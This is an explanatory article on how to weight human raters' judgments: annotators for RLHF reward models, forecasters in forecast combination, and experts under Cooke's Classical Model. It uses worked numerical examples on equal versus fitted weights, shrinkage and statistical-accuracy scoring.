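# Weighting human raters by track record or by inferred rationality

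## What are the two ways of deciding whose judgment counts for more?

Weighting raters means letting some people's judgments count for more than others' when several people judge the same thing. Risk analysts do this with panels of experts, and forecasting organisations do it with crowds of forecasters. AI developers sometimes do it with annotators, who compare a model's answers so that the model can learn which are better. If three annotators prefer chatbot answer A and two prefer answer B, A wins under equal weighting, where every rater's judgment counts the same. But if two of the three who chose A were clicking at random, the remaining votes favour B by two to one, and a developer who knew this would want to discount the random clicks.

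Annotators often disagree, even when they are experts. MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, each labeled by four annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that these annotators disagreed about the better answer on roughly 39% of pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Two of the four annotators on each pair were screened experts, and Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that those two gave different labels half the time.

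Developers often deal with this bluntly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia collected three to five scores per pair for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They averaged the three scores that agreed most, regardless of who gave them, and discarded the pair if those three lay more than 2 points apart. Suppose the five annotators above had given −2, −1, −1, 1 and 2. The three closest scores are −2, −1 and −1, so the pair enters the dataset as a slight preference for A, and the other two scores are dropped.

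In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the justification for counting some votes for more depends on what the annotators are there to do. They may be standing in for the developers, who have no time to judge every case, and then the most trustworthy votes are those that match what the developers would have said. They may be supplying evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, and then experts' votes should count for more. If the fact is what a community finds offensive, though, the raters need to represent that community, and their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to know. Annotators may also have some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public. A vote then counts because of who cast it, so inaccuracy is not a reason to give it less weight. The two methods of learning weights from data fit best with the view of annotators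 as evidence about a fact, because both assume that there is a right answer and that some raters are better at identifying it.

The five votes can't show whether that holds. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could come from one annotator misreading the post or from a real difference in what people count as hate speech. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds a third possibility, ambiguity in the text. Any case for unequal weights therefore needs evidence beyond the split, and the obvious source is how the same raters behaved on other questions.

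### From comparisons to a trained model

In AI training, the votes matter because developers use them to change how a model answers, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. It produces two or more answers to each of many prompts, and annotators say which they prefer. From these comparisons the developers fit a reward model, a function that gives any answer a score. This is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The model in training then answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

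So the human votes affect the finished system only through the reward model's score. If the votes make that score wrong, training will optimize the language model for the wrong score. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it relies on the same assumption about how people choose.

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers. Then

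P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 0.4, e^−0.4 is about 0.67, and the probability is 1/1.67, or about 60%, which is three raters in five. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable under the formula. If the developer enters the five votes separately and nothing else bears on the pair, the best gap between the scores is about 0.4. If the developer takes a majority vote first and enters only the label "A wins", a larger gap always makes that label more probable, so the pair taken alone sets no upper limit on the gap. The way votes are counted therefore affects the reward even before any weights are applied.

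The formula does not include who voted. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula implicitly assumes all annotators choose by the same mechanism, although real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. For mathematics, code and other tasks where software can check an answer, developers also use the result of the check as the reward. They use human comparisons mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, where an answer key is hardest to write.

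### A track record or a pattern of choices

The older way to learn weights is to test the raters. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how this works on expert panels. Each expert answers the client's questions, whose answers nobody knows, and test questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst will learn. Experts state both what they expect and how uncertain they are. The analyst scores them on the test questions by how well their stated uncertainty matched the truth and how informative it was. Each expert's score becomes a performance weight for the client's questions. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke collected from 2006 to early 2015, panels of 4 to 21 experts answered between 7 and 17 test questions each.

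Crowdsourcing platforms do something similar with "gold" questions, mixing items with agreed answers into the work and checking who gets them right. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, call this the default on many platforms. They want an alternative because gold questions cost money and many tasks don't have any.

The alternative, inferring rationality, doesn't require known correct answers. Suppose the five annotators also compared two hundred other pairs of answers. Four of them almost always choose in line with a common ranking of the answers, while the fifth agrees with that ranking about half the time, as if choosing at random. An algorithm that jointly estimates the answers' scores and the annotators' reliability will fit these data best by inferring that the fifth annotator's choices have almost nothing to do with the scores.

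The usual measure of this is inferred rationality, written β, a number for each rater that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the version that Shejole and colleagues use, a rater with β = 1 chooses as the ordinary formula describes, a rater with β = 0 is a spammer who clicks at random, and a rater with β = −1 systematically picks the worse answer. β acts as a weight when the scores are fitted, so a choice by a rater with β near zero barely moves them, and a choice by a rater with a negative β counts in reverse. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead models each rater as judging properly with some probability and guessing the rest of the time. This handles random clicking but cannot represent a rater who systematically picks the worse answer.

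| | Track record | Inferred rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Answers to test questions, and the true answers | Overlapping choices, with a rater's identity on each |
| Puts out | A score per rater, which becomes a performance weight | A β per rater, together with scores for the answers |
| Assumes | Skill on the test questions carries over to the questions of interest | All raters respond to one shared reward and differ in how closely they follow it |

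Public datasets often lack the seemingly modest inputs in the right-hand column. Jha wanted to compare groups of annotators across several datasets but had to drop two. Each PRISM conversation has a single participant, so no two people rate the same item, and HelpSteer2 provides combined scores with no record of who gave which rating. It is hard to tell an unusual rater from an unusual pair of answers when raters don't share items, and β can't be assigned to individual raters without their identities. A reward model that generalises across prompts might partly make up for the missing overlap, since it ties different conversations to one function, but the estimate for each rater would then depend on that generalisation being right.

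The more important difference is in what the two methods assume about the standard for good judgment. A track record can show that a rater who disagrees with everyone is right, because its standard comes from outside the group, whereas inferred rationality can't do this for someone who disagrees across the board, because its only standard is the pattern in the group's own choices. A single β is also crude, since the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others, as Liu and colleagues note. Performance weights have a similar problem, because an expert can do well on the test questions and badly on the ones the client is paying for.

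### Selecting, rescaling and weighting comparisons

Weighting a rater means assigning that person a number and applying it to all of their judgments. In the earlier 3–2 split, suppose one annotator who chose A has a weight of 1, the other two who chose A have weights of 0.2 each, and both who chose B have weights of 1. The tally becomes 1.4 for A and 2.0 for B, so B wins instead of A. Several other practices also change how much a judgment counts and are easily mistaken for weighting raters.

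The more common way is selection, which decides who takes part and then usually counts everyone who remains equally. For the image-preference data in *HPSv3* (2025), annotators had to agree with the judgment of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. OpenAI's InstructGPT team, by Coyne's account, screened candidates partly on agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%, whereas Anthropic, in its early RLHF work, banned a few people for very poor work and otherwise did not filter on agreement. Selection can also happen after the ratings are collected. The vendor behind *HelpSteer2* (2024) removed the work of annotators whom it judged untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. In forecasting, the Good Judgment Project picked its "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people by their past performance. Like weighting, selection can use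 a track record or agreement with other raters, but it ignores the difference between a rater who barely passed and one who passed easily.

Rescaling corrects for how a rater uses the scale without changing how much that rater's judgment counts. Wang and colleagues saw a likely case of the problem in their Nvidia data. Annotators from one vendor mostly rated one answer "better" than the other, while those from a second vendor mostly chose ratings around "slightly better". The vendors may have trained people differently, or the second vendor's prompts may have been easier. If training was the cause, the remedy is to translate the second group's "slightly better" into the first group's "better", and neither group deserves less trust. Analysts also score experts on "calibration", which can be confusing because to an engineer the word means adjusting an instrument. Colson and Cooke therefore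 prefer the term "statistical accuracy", since their method scores experts without adjusting their answers.

Developers also weight individual comparisons, regardless of who made them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each comparison's contribution to the fit by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries multipliers of 1, 3 and 10, according to how far apart the two answers are in quality. Weights can also adjust for the number of comparisons per prompt. Lambert describes how InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so the developers averaged within each prompt to stop the longer rankings from dominating. The Nvidia rule that keeps the three closest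 scores in effect gives the other scores a weight of zero, so an annotator's score can be dropped for one pair and count fully for the next.

These practices interact. If a developer weights each comparison by preference strength and one group of annotators habitually uses stronger words, that group's comparisons will count for more, even though nobody decided that its members were better judges.

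### Testing on questions the weights have not seen

Learned weights will nearly always look good on the data used to set them. Suppose twenty raters answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. The chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right is about two in three. An analyst who gives that rater all the weight will report at least 80% accuracy on those ten questions but can expect 50% on the next ten. Equal weights don't depend on the answers, so their accuracy isn't inflated in this way. Comparing the two methods on the questions used to set the weights therefore favors learned weights.

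The fair comparison is an out-of-sample test, which scores both methods on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Ideally those would be the client's own questions, but Colson and Cooke explain that this is rarely possible, because people turn to expert judgment when the answers are unavailable. Analysts therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. With ten test questions, an analyst might set the weights on eight and check them on the other two, then repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and average the results. Each set of weights is based on fewer questions than the client's final weights would be, so it is somewhat noisier.

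The test for reward models starts the same way. The developer holds back some comparisons, trains one reward model on the rest with equal weights and another with inferred weights, and checks which predicts the held-back votes better. But if those votes come from the same annotators, some of them are votes that a good weighting scheme would discount, and a reward model can score worse for failing to match a spammer. A more informative test uses labels from people the developer has independent reason to trust, or questions with known answers. Both options rely, for checking, on the outside standard that inferred rationality was meant to avoid.

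## Why can equal weights beat weights fitted to data?

Fitted weights beat equal weights only when weighting raters differently improves accuracy by more than errors in estimating the weights reduce it, and the possible improvement is often small. The easiest way to see this is to work out how much an organiser would gain from knowing exactly how good each rater is, and then remove that knowledge.

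### Yes-or-no questions

Suppose several raters answer a question whose true answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Each rater has some probability p of being right, whichever answer is true, and the raters make their mistakes independently. If the truth is yes, the chance of seeing a particular set of votes is p for each yes-voter times 1 − p for each no-voter, all multiplied together. If the truth is no, the two factors swap places. Dividing the first product by the second leaves a factor of p/(1 − p) for each yes vote and the inverse for each no vote. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so yes is the likelier answer whenever

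sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over yes-voters > sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over no-voters

The best weight for a rater is therefore log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) credits the rule to Nitzan and Paroush and to Shapley and Grofman, who published it in the early 1980s. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the opposite answer.

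In a panel of three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41 (using natural logarithms). The two weaker raters have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the strong one, and the weighted panel is right 90% of the time. A majority vote is right when the strong rater and at least one weak rater are right (75.6%) or when only the two weak raters are right (3.6%), for a total of 79.2%. Knowing the accuracies therefore improves the panel's accuracy by almost 11 percentage points.

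If the accuracies are instead 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, the weights become 0.85, 0.62 and 0.41. Any two of these add up to more than the third, so the weighted verdict always matches the majority verdict, and both are right 71.9% of the time. The organiser knows exactly how much the raters differ in skill, but using that knowledge doesn't make the verdict more accurate here.

Weighting can even do harm when the organiser has to estimate the weights. Suppose each rater in the second panel answers 20 test questions. The best rater, whose true accuracy is 0.7, should get 14 right on average. If that rater gets 15 and the others score exactly their true accuracies, the best rater's estimated weight rises to 1.10, more than the other two combined (1.02). The panel then repeats the best rater's answers, and its accuracy falls from 71.9% to 70%. The best rater will get 15 or more right about 42% of the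 time. In the first panel, 20 questions are enough, because the other two could outvote the strong rater only if that rater got 13 or fewer right, which has about a one in 400 chance of happening.

The formula also gives an infinite weight to a rater with a perfect score, because their estimated accuracy is 1. A rater with a true accuracy of 0.9 has about a 12% chance of getting all 20 questions right.

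### Numerical forecasts

Much of the research on this problem concerns forecasts of quantities, such as next year's economic growth. The standard starting point is a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining two forecasts. Assume that neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low. Their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

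w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is smallest at

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With uncorrelated errors, w* reduces to σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), so each forecaster's weight is inversely proportional to their error variance. If the variances are 1 and 1.5, the best weight on the first forecaster is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and the combined variance is 0.36 × 1 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.600. Equal weights give 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.625. The best weights therefore reduce the combined variance by only 4%, even though the second forecaster's error variance is 50% larger than the first's.

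Most of the benefit comes from combining the forecasts at all. A plain average reduces the variance by 0.375 from the better forecaster's 1, and perfect weights reduce it by a further 0.025. Averaging also helps with probability forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) proves that, for a broad family of scoring rules, an average of forecasts does better than its members do on average, by an amount that depends only on how much they disagree. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters say 90% and 50%, and the event happens. They score 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13 on average, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.53 on average and the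 average forecast scores 0.49. Averaging improves the score by 0.04 either way, without anyone needing to know which forecaster is better.

Correlated errors make the best weights more extreme. If the two forecasters above have a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the first a weight of 1.35 and the second a weight of −0.35. The second forecaster's error is then mostly a magnified copy of the first's, so subtracting some of the second forecast cancels part of the error they share. According to Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) in *The forecast combination puzzle*, with two forecasters, one weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.82 here.

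### The cost of estimating the weights

In practice the organiser has to estimate w* from past cases. In the uncorrelated example, the variance of the combined error at any weight w works out as

0.600 + 2.5(w − 0.6)²

Equal weights differ from the best weight by 0.1, which increases the loss by 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025. An estimated weight's error varies from one estimate to the next, and the average increase in loss is 2.5 times the estimate's mean squared error. So estimation beats equal weighting only if the estimate's typical (root-mean-square) error is below 0.1.

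If the errors follow a normal distribution, it takes about 23 past cases to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1. After n cases, the logarithm of the ratio between the two estimated variances has a standard error of about 2/√n. A small change in that logarithm changes the weight w by w(1 − w) = 0.24 times as much, so the weight's standard error is about 0.48/√n.

| Past cases | Typical error of the estimated weight | Expected variance of the combined error |
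|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.658 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.625 (same as equal weights) |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.612 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.606 |

The break-even point of 23 cases is higher than the 7 to 17 test questions in Colson and Cooke's expert panels. It doesn't apply directly to those panels, because they compute weights by a different method and their experts may differ by more than these two forecasters do. But it shows why the number of test questions matters.

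More raters make the problem worse. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) considers weights estimated by regression, which takes correlations into account. Under the most favorable conditions, estimating the weights raises the expected squared error by a fraction of (m − 1)/T, where m is the number of forecasters and T the number of past cases. (The numerator is m − 1 because the weights must sum to one, so the last weight follows from the others.) For the two forecasters above, this increase cancels the 4% gain at 24 cases, which is close to the earlier answer. With eight forecasters and the same proportional gain, it does so at 168 cases.

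The potential gain could also grow with the number of forecasters, so Elliott and Liao ask how large it is likely to be. They look at predictions of US economic growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that goes back to 1968. The forecasters' errors have similar variances and strong positive correlations. Elliott and Liao then simulate many possible groups of forecasters whose errors have equal variances and no negative correlations, and whose best weights are never negative. With seven forecasters and 100 past cases, nearly all the possible gains are smaller than the error added by estimating the weights, and with 200 cases, 90% of them are.

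The assumption of equal variances matters a lot because it rules out the most obvious reason to weight people unequally: some are much better than others. The assumption seems reasonable for professional economists who read the same data, but it would poorly describe a crowd of annotators that includes spammers.

Even with equal variances, averaging can do badly if the group contains many near-copies. Elliott and Liao show that, under their restrictions, averaging everyone does worst when the best weights drop some forecasters and average the rest. In one simulation with 100 past cases, two of eight forecasters should get all the weight, and the other six make almost identical forecasts. Regression weights give a mean squared error of 1.61, against 1.74 for equal weights. Searching for the best subset and averaging it lowers the error to 1.53. But if seven of the eight should get equal weight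 and only one is redundant, equal weights have the lowest error, at 1.16, against 1.23 for regression and 1.21 for the subset search.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Researchers knew that simple averages worked well long before they agreed on why. In *Combination forecasts of output growth in a seven-country data set*, Stock and Watson (2004) combined forecasts based on up to 73 economic indicators per country, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999. The individual forecasts were unstable and on average did worse than a simple benchmark that used only past growth. Combinations often beat that benchmark, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, had weights that depended least on each forecast's recent performance. Stock and Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the general pattern that simple combinations repeatedly beat sophisticated ones that should, in theory,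 be at least as good.

The pattern also appears outside economic models and in newer studies. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data in the M4 forecasting competition. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues tested many weighting schemes on human experts in the European Central Bank's forecaster survey, and few beat the plain average for growth or unemployment. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) reports that the results for inflation were more promising, but that the improvement became hard to see once the data included the financial crisis.

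Estimation error is the best-supported explanation. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue for it using simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier Stock and Watson study. If the best weights are equal or close to it, estimated weights scatter around them and can only add error. The loss is usually small, and Smith and Wallis think the advantage of the simple average in the Stock and Watson example has no practical importance. So the puzzle may mostly consist of near-ties, where even the best weights would have improved little on equal ones.

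Smith and Wallis also recommend ignoring the correlations between forecasters when estimating weights, even though the best weights depend on them. The earlier example shows why this can make sense. Suppose the two forecasters, with variances of 1 and 1.5, have a true correlation of 0.7, but the organiser estimates it as 0.9 and uses the resulting weights of 1.35 and −0.35. The combined variance is 1.19, worse than the 1.05 from equal weights. Treating the correlation as zero gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a combined variance of 1.01. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues cite large comparisons from 1974 and 1983 in which combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to account for them.

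Claeskens and colleagues treat the weight as a random quantity with its own variance, whereas the usual derivation finds the best fixed weights and then plugs in estimates without accounting for their error. If the weight is independent of the new forecasts, the variance of the combination gains an extra term equal to the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts (2.5 in the uncorrelated example above). If the weight is not independent of the forecasts, the combination can be biased even though each forecast is unbiased. A combination with estimated weights is no longer guaranteed to beat the better forecaster alone, let alone the plain average.

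In their simulations, which used 30 past observations, when the two forecasts were about equally accurate, estimating the weights with correlations raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with equal weights, while estimating them without correlations barely raised it. When one forecast was much better, estimated weights cut the error variance by up to about 15%.

Past accuracy is often a poor guide to future accuracy, though the example so far has assumed it is a fair one. Suppose the two forecasters with variances of 1 and 1.5 swap places because the economy changes in a way that suits the second one's methods. The old weight of 0.6 on the first forecaster now gives a variance of 0.700, against 0.625 for equal weights, even if the organiser estimated that weight from a thousand cases. Using only recent cases helps weights adapt but makes them noisier. With the last 20 cases, the typical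 error in the example is back above 0.1.

Fitted weights can also fail when the kind of question changes. Martini and Sprenger imagine an economist with a good record on economic indicators and a political scientist with a good record on geopolitics, who both forecast China's growth over the next 50 years. Which record is relevant depends on what will drive growth, which nobody knows yet. They take this as an argument for equal weights.

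### Doubts about the puzzle

Qian and colleagues think researchers have made equal weighting look more robust than it is. Analysts usually remove poor forecasts before combining the rest, and professional forecasters do some screening themselves before publishing. The remaining forecasts are similar in quality, which is when averaging works best. Studies in which the average does badly may also get less attention.

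Qian and colleagues illustrate the danger of equal weights with a case where one forecast comes from essentially the correct model and the other is just the historical average. Weighting them equally leaves a quarter of the predictable variation in the error, however much data accumulate. The sensible goal here is to match the best forecaster, which adds less error than trying to find the best combination. With plenty of past data, the error added by trying to match the best forecaster grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, whereas the error added by searching for the best combination grows almost in proportion to the number. Some failures of sophisticated weighting may therefore come from methods that seek the best combination when it would improve little on one good forecaster.

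Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, question whether the usual statistical tests can detect when estimated weights are better than equal ones. In one of their simulations, the best weights on two models are 0.25 and 0.75. They estimate weights on half the observations and compare them with equal weights on the other half. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the usual test detects the advantage of the estimated weights less than half the time. So a study that reports "no significant difference" from equal weights may have had little chance of finding one.

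Low statistical power is a good reason not to read a non-significant result as a tie. It doesn't explain why equal weights sometimes have the lower measured error, and it makes it hard to show that they are truly better. It also fits the near-ties account quite well, since differences that take a thousand observations to detect are often small.

Frazier and colleagues go further and argue that better estimation can remove the puzzle. The usual procedure fits each forecasting model on its own, then fits the weights. They instead choose the models' parameters and the weights together to make the combined forecast as accurate as possible. This eliminated the puzzle on daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index. The approach works when the organiser can adjust the models being combined. Human raters' judgments are already made, so the organiser can only fit the weights, which is the step where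 the problem arises.

### How wrong the weights can be

Weights don't have to be perfect to beat equal ones. Martini and Sprenger set out conditions for this, from work by Klein and Sprenger. They assume raters who are unbiased and make independent errors, so the best weights are proportional to one over each rater's error variance. Imperfect weights then beat equal weights if either of these holds:

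- A better rater never gets less weight than a worse one, and the ratio between their weights never exceeds the ratio between their best weights.
- Every rater's weight lies somewhere between the equal weight and that rater's best weight.

The second condition allows some mistakes in the ranking. Suppose three raters have best weights of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22, and the organiser gives them 0.35, 0.38 and 0.27. The organiser has put the second rater ahead of the first, but each weight is between one third and its best value. If the best possible variance is 1, the organiser's weights give 1.02 and equal weights give 1.08.

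Both conditions limit how far the weights can depart from equality. Martini and Sprenger summarize the results by saying that a correct ranking, or even a positive correlation between expertise and influence, is enough, but this leaves out the limit. In the two-forecaster example, a weight of 0.75 on the better forecaster ranks the two correctly but gives a variance of 0.656, worse than the 0.625 from equal weights. Only weights between 0.5 and 0.7 on the better forecaster beat equal weighting. An organiser who is unsure how much better someone is should therefore favour a modest difference in weights.

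The results still hold under some departures from the assumptions. If raters are biased, the weighted average of their biases must also be no larger than the plain average. An environmentalist and a developer's employee, for example, may both estimate a project's effect on a habitat in good faith and still lean in opposite directions. Their biases offset each other in a plain average, and giving one of them more weight can undo this. If errors are correlated, the results hold as long as better raters share less of their error with the rest of the group than worse raters do.

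That last condition can easily fail, for instance if the best raters all learned from the same teacher. Suppose two good raters have error variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and a third has a variance of 1.5 and errors independent of theirs. Weights based only on accuracy are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, which give a combined variance of 0.516. Equal weights give 0.500, and no other weights can do better. Elliott and Liao note that equal weights are exactly optimal whenever the sum of a rater's variance and covariances with the other raters is the same for every rater. Here the sum is 1 + 0.5 for each good rater and 1.5 for the third, whose independence exactly makes up for lower accuracy.

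### Shrinkage

If exaggerated differences between raters are the main danger, a natural remedy is to estimate the differences and then reduce them. Shrinkage does this by pulling each rater's estimated value towards the group average:

shrunken value = group average + k × (rater's estimate − group average), where k = τ²/(τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the raters' true values, and V is the variance that a rater's estimate would have through luck alone. If τ² is zero or V is very large, k is close to 0 and all raters get nearly the same value, which amounts to equal weighting. If V is tiny compared with τ², k is close to 1 and the fitted values barely change. Shrinkage can therefore produce equal weights, fully fitted weights or anything in between, depending on the data.

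The formula is the Bates-Granger weight in another setting. An organiser has two estimates of how good a rater is, the rater's own test score and the group average. The score's error has variance V. The group average's error has variance τ², the variance of raters' true skill around that average. The errors are uncorrelated, so the best weight on the score is τ²/(τ² + V).

Suppose raters' true accuracies average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so τ² is 0.0025. On 20 test questions, luck adds a variance of about 0.7 × 0.3/20 = 0.0105 to each score, so k is 0.19. A rater who gets 18 out of 20 right has a raw score of 0.9 but a shrunken accuracy of 0.74. The log-odds rule would give this rater 2.6 times the weight of an average rater based on the raw score, but 1.2 times based on the shrunken accuracy. If the rater still scored 90% after 200 questions, k would be 0.70 and the estimate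 would be 0.84. If the standard deviation of true accuracy were 0.15 instead, 18 out of 20 would be enough for an estimate of about 0.84.

The real spread, τ², is also unknown, but the observed variance of the scores is roughly τ² + V, so subtracting V gives an estimate of it. The scores of the twenty raters who toss coins on ten questions have a variance of about 0.025, which is what we would expect from luck alone. The estimate of τ² is therefore about zero, and the rater who happened to get eight right gets the same weight as everyone else. With only a handful of raters, though, this estimate is very noisy. An organiser can apply the same formula to an annotator's inferred rationality β if they can estimate how uncertain each β is.

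Forecasters have shrunk the weights themselves in much the same way. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues describe a 1990 method by Diebold and Pauly that pulls regression weights towards values chosen in advance, such as equal weights. A 2019 method by Diebold and Shin first sets some forecasters' weights to zero, then pulls the rest towards equality.

In simulations by Elliott and Liao, shrinking regression weights towards equality protected against bad estimates but gave up some large gains. When seven of eight forecasters deserved equal weight, shrinkage matched the plain average at 1.16 (lower is better), while unshrunken regression scored 1.23. When only two of the eight deserved any weight, shrinkage scored 1.70, barely better than the average's 1.74 and well short of regression's 1.61. As a precaution, shrinking this strongly sacrifices little accuracy when raters are similar, but much more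 when most of them add nothing.

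## How does structured expert judgment turn test questions into weights?

The best-known method for computing performance weights is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count more than a hundred expert panels that have used it in fields from volcanology to investment banking. The model is named after classical statistics because the analyst treats each expert's answers as a hypothesis and tests it against data.

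Experts in a Classical Model study usually answer each question with three numbers, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, rather than the single number each forecaster gave in the previous section. Suppose an analyst asks what percentage of a bay's oysters carry a parasite, and an expert answers 30, 50 and 70. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 30, an even chance that it is below 50, and a 5% chance that it is above 70. The test questions, usually about ten, take the same form.

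### Statistical accuracy

The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's uncertainty is right, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. The analyst counts where the true values of the N test questions fell, turns the counts into shares s₁ to s₄, and computes

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

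The sum in brackets is the relative information between the observed and expected shares. It is zero if they match exactly and grows as they diverge. (An empty interval contributes nothing.)

The analyst then converts T into a p-value, the probability that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would get a T at least this large by chance. The model uses the chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, because the four shares sum to one and so only three can vary freely. The p-value is the expert's statistical accuracy, and higher is better.

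If an expert answers ten test questions and has counts of 0, 5, 5, 0, the sum in brackets is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.105, so T is 20 × 0.105 = 2.11 and the statistical accuracy is about 0.55. An overconfident expert might have counts of 3, 2, 2, 3, with six true values outside the 90% ranges when we would expect one. The sum is then 0.751, T is 15.0, and the statistical accuracy is about 0.002.

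Small differences between high scores mean little. The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4, 1, because an interval can't contain 4.5 true values. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that one expert's median was exactly right on four of them. That expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, which changed that expert's counts to 1, 6, 2, 1. The score also ignores how far a median is from the truth. Cooke (2008) replied to critics that the goal is accurate and informative distributions, not point estimates.

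Luck also affects the weights. With many independent test questions, an expert whose percentiles are exactly right is equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1, as with p-values when the hypothesis is true. If two such experts sit on the same panel and their luck is independent, half the time one will score at least twice as high as the other. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores above a threshold such as 0.05, but the weights are proportional to the scores, so these differences still affect the result.

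With ten questions, the chi-square distribution is only a rough approximation, because each outer interval is expected to contain an average of 0.5 true values. Cooke (2022) acknowledges in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but adds that panels usually contain them.

### Informativeness

An expert could be statistically accurate by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model has another score for how concentrated the answers are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. For percentages, the range can simply be 0 to 100. The analyst assumes that the expert's probability is spread evenly within each of the four intervals. If the intervals cover fractions r₁ to r₄ of the range, the expert's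 informativeness on that question is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

For the answer 30, 50, 70, the fractions are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the informativeness score is 0.55. For 40, 50, 60, it is 1.15, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score. The score measures how concentrated the probability is, so a wide range can also score high. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert who answers 15, 17, 75 also gets 1.15, because almost half the probability lies between 15 and 17.

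### From scores to weights

Each expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times average informativeness. Here is a panel of three, with assumed informativeness scores:

| Expert | Counts | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.440 | 78% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.121 | 21% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0.6% |

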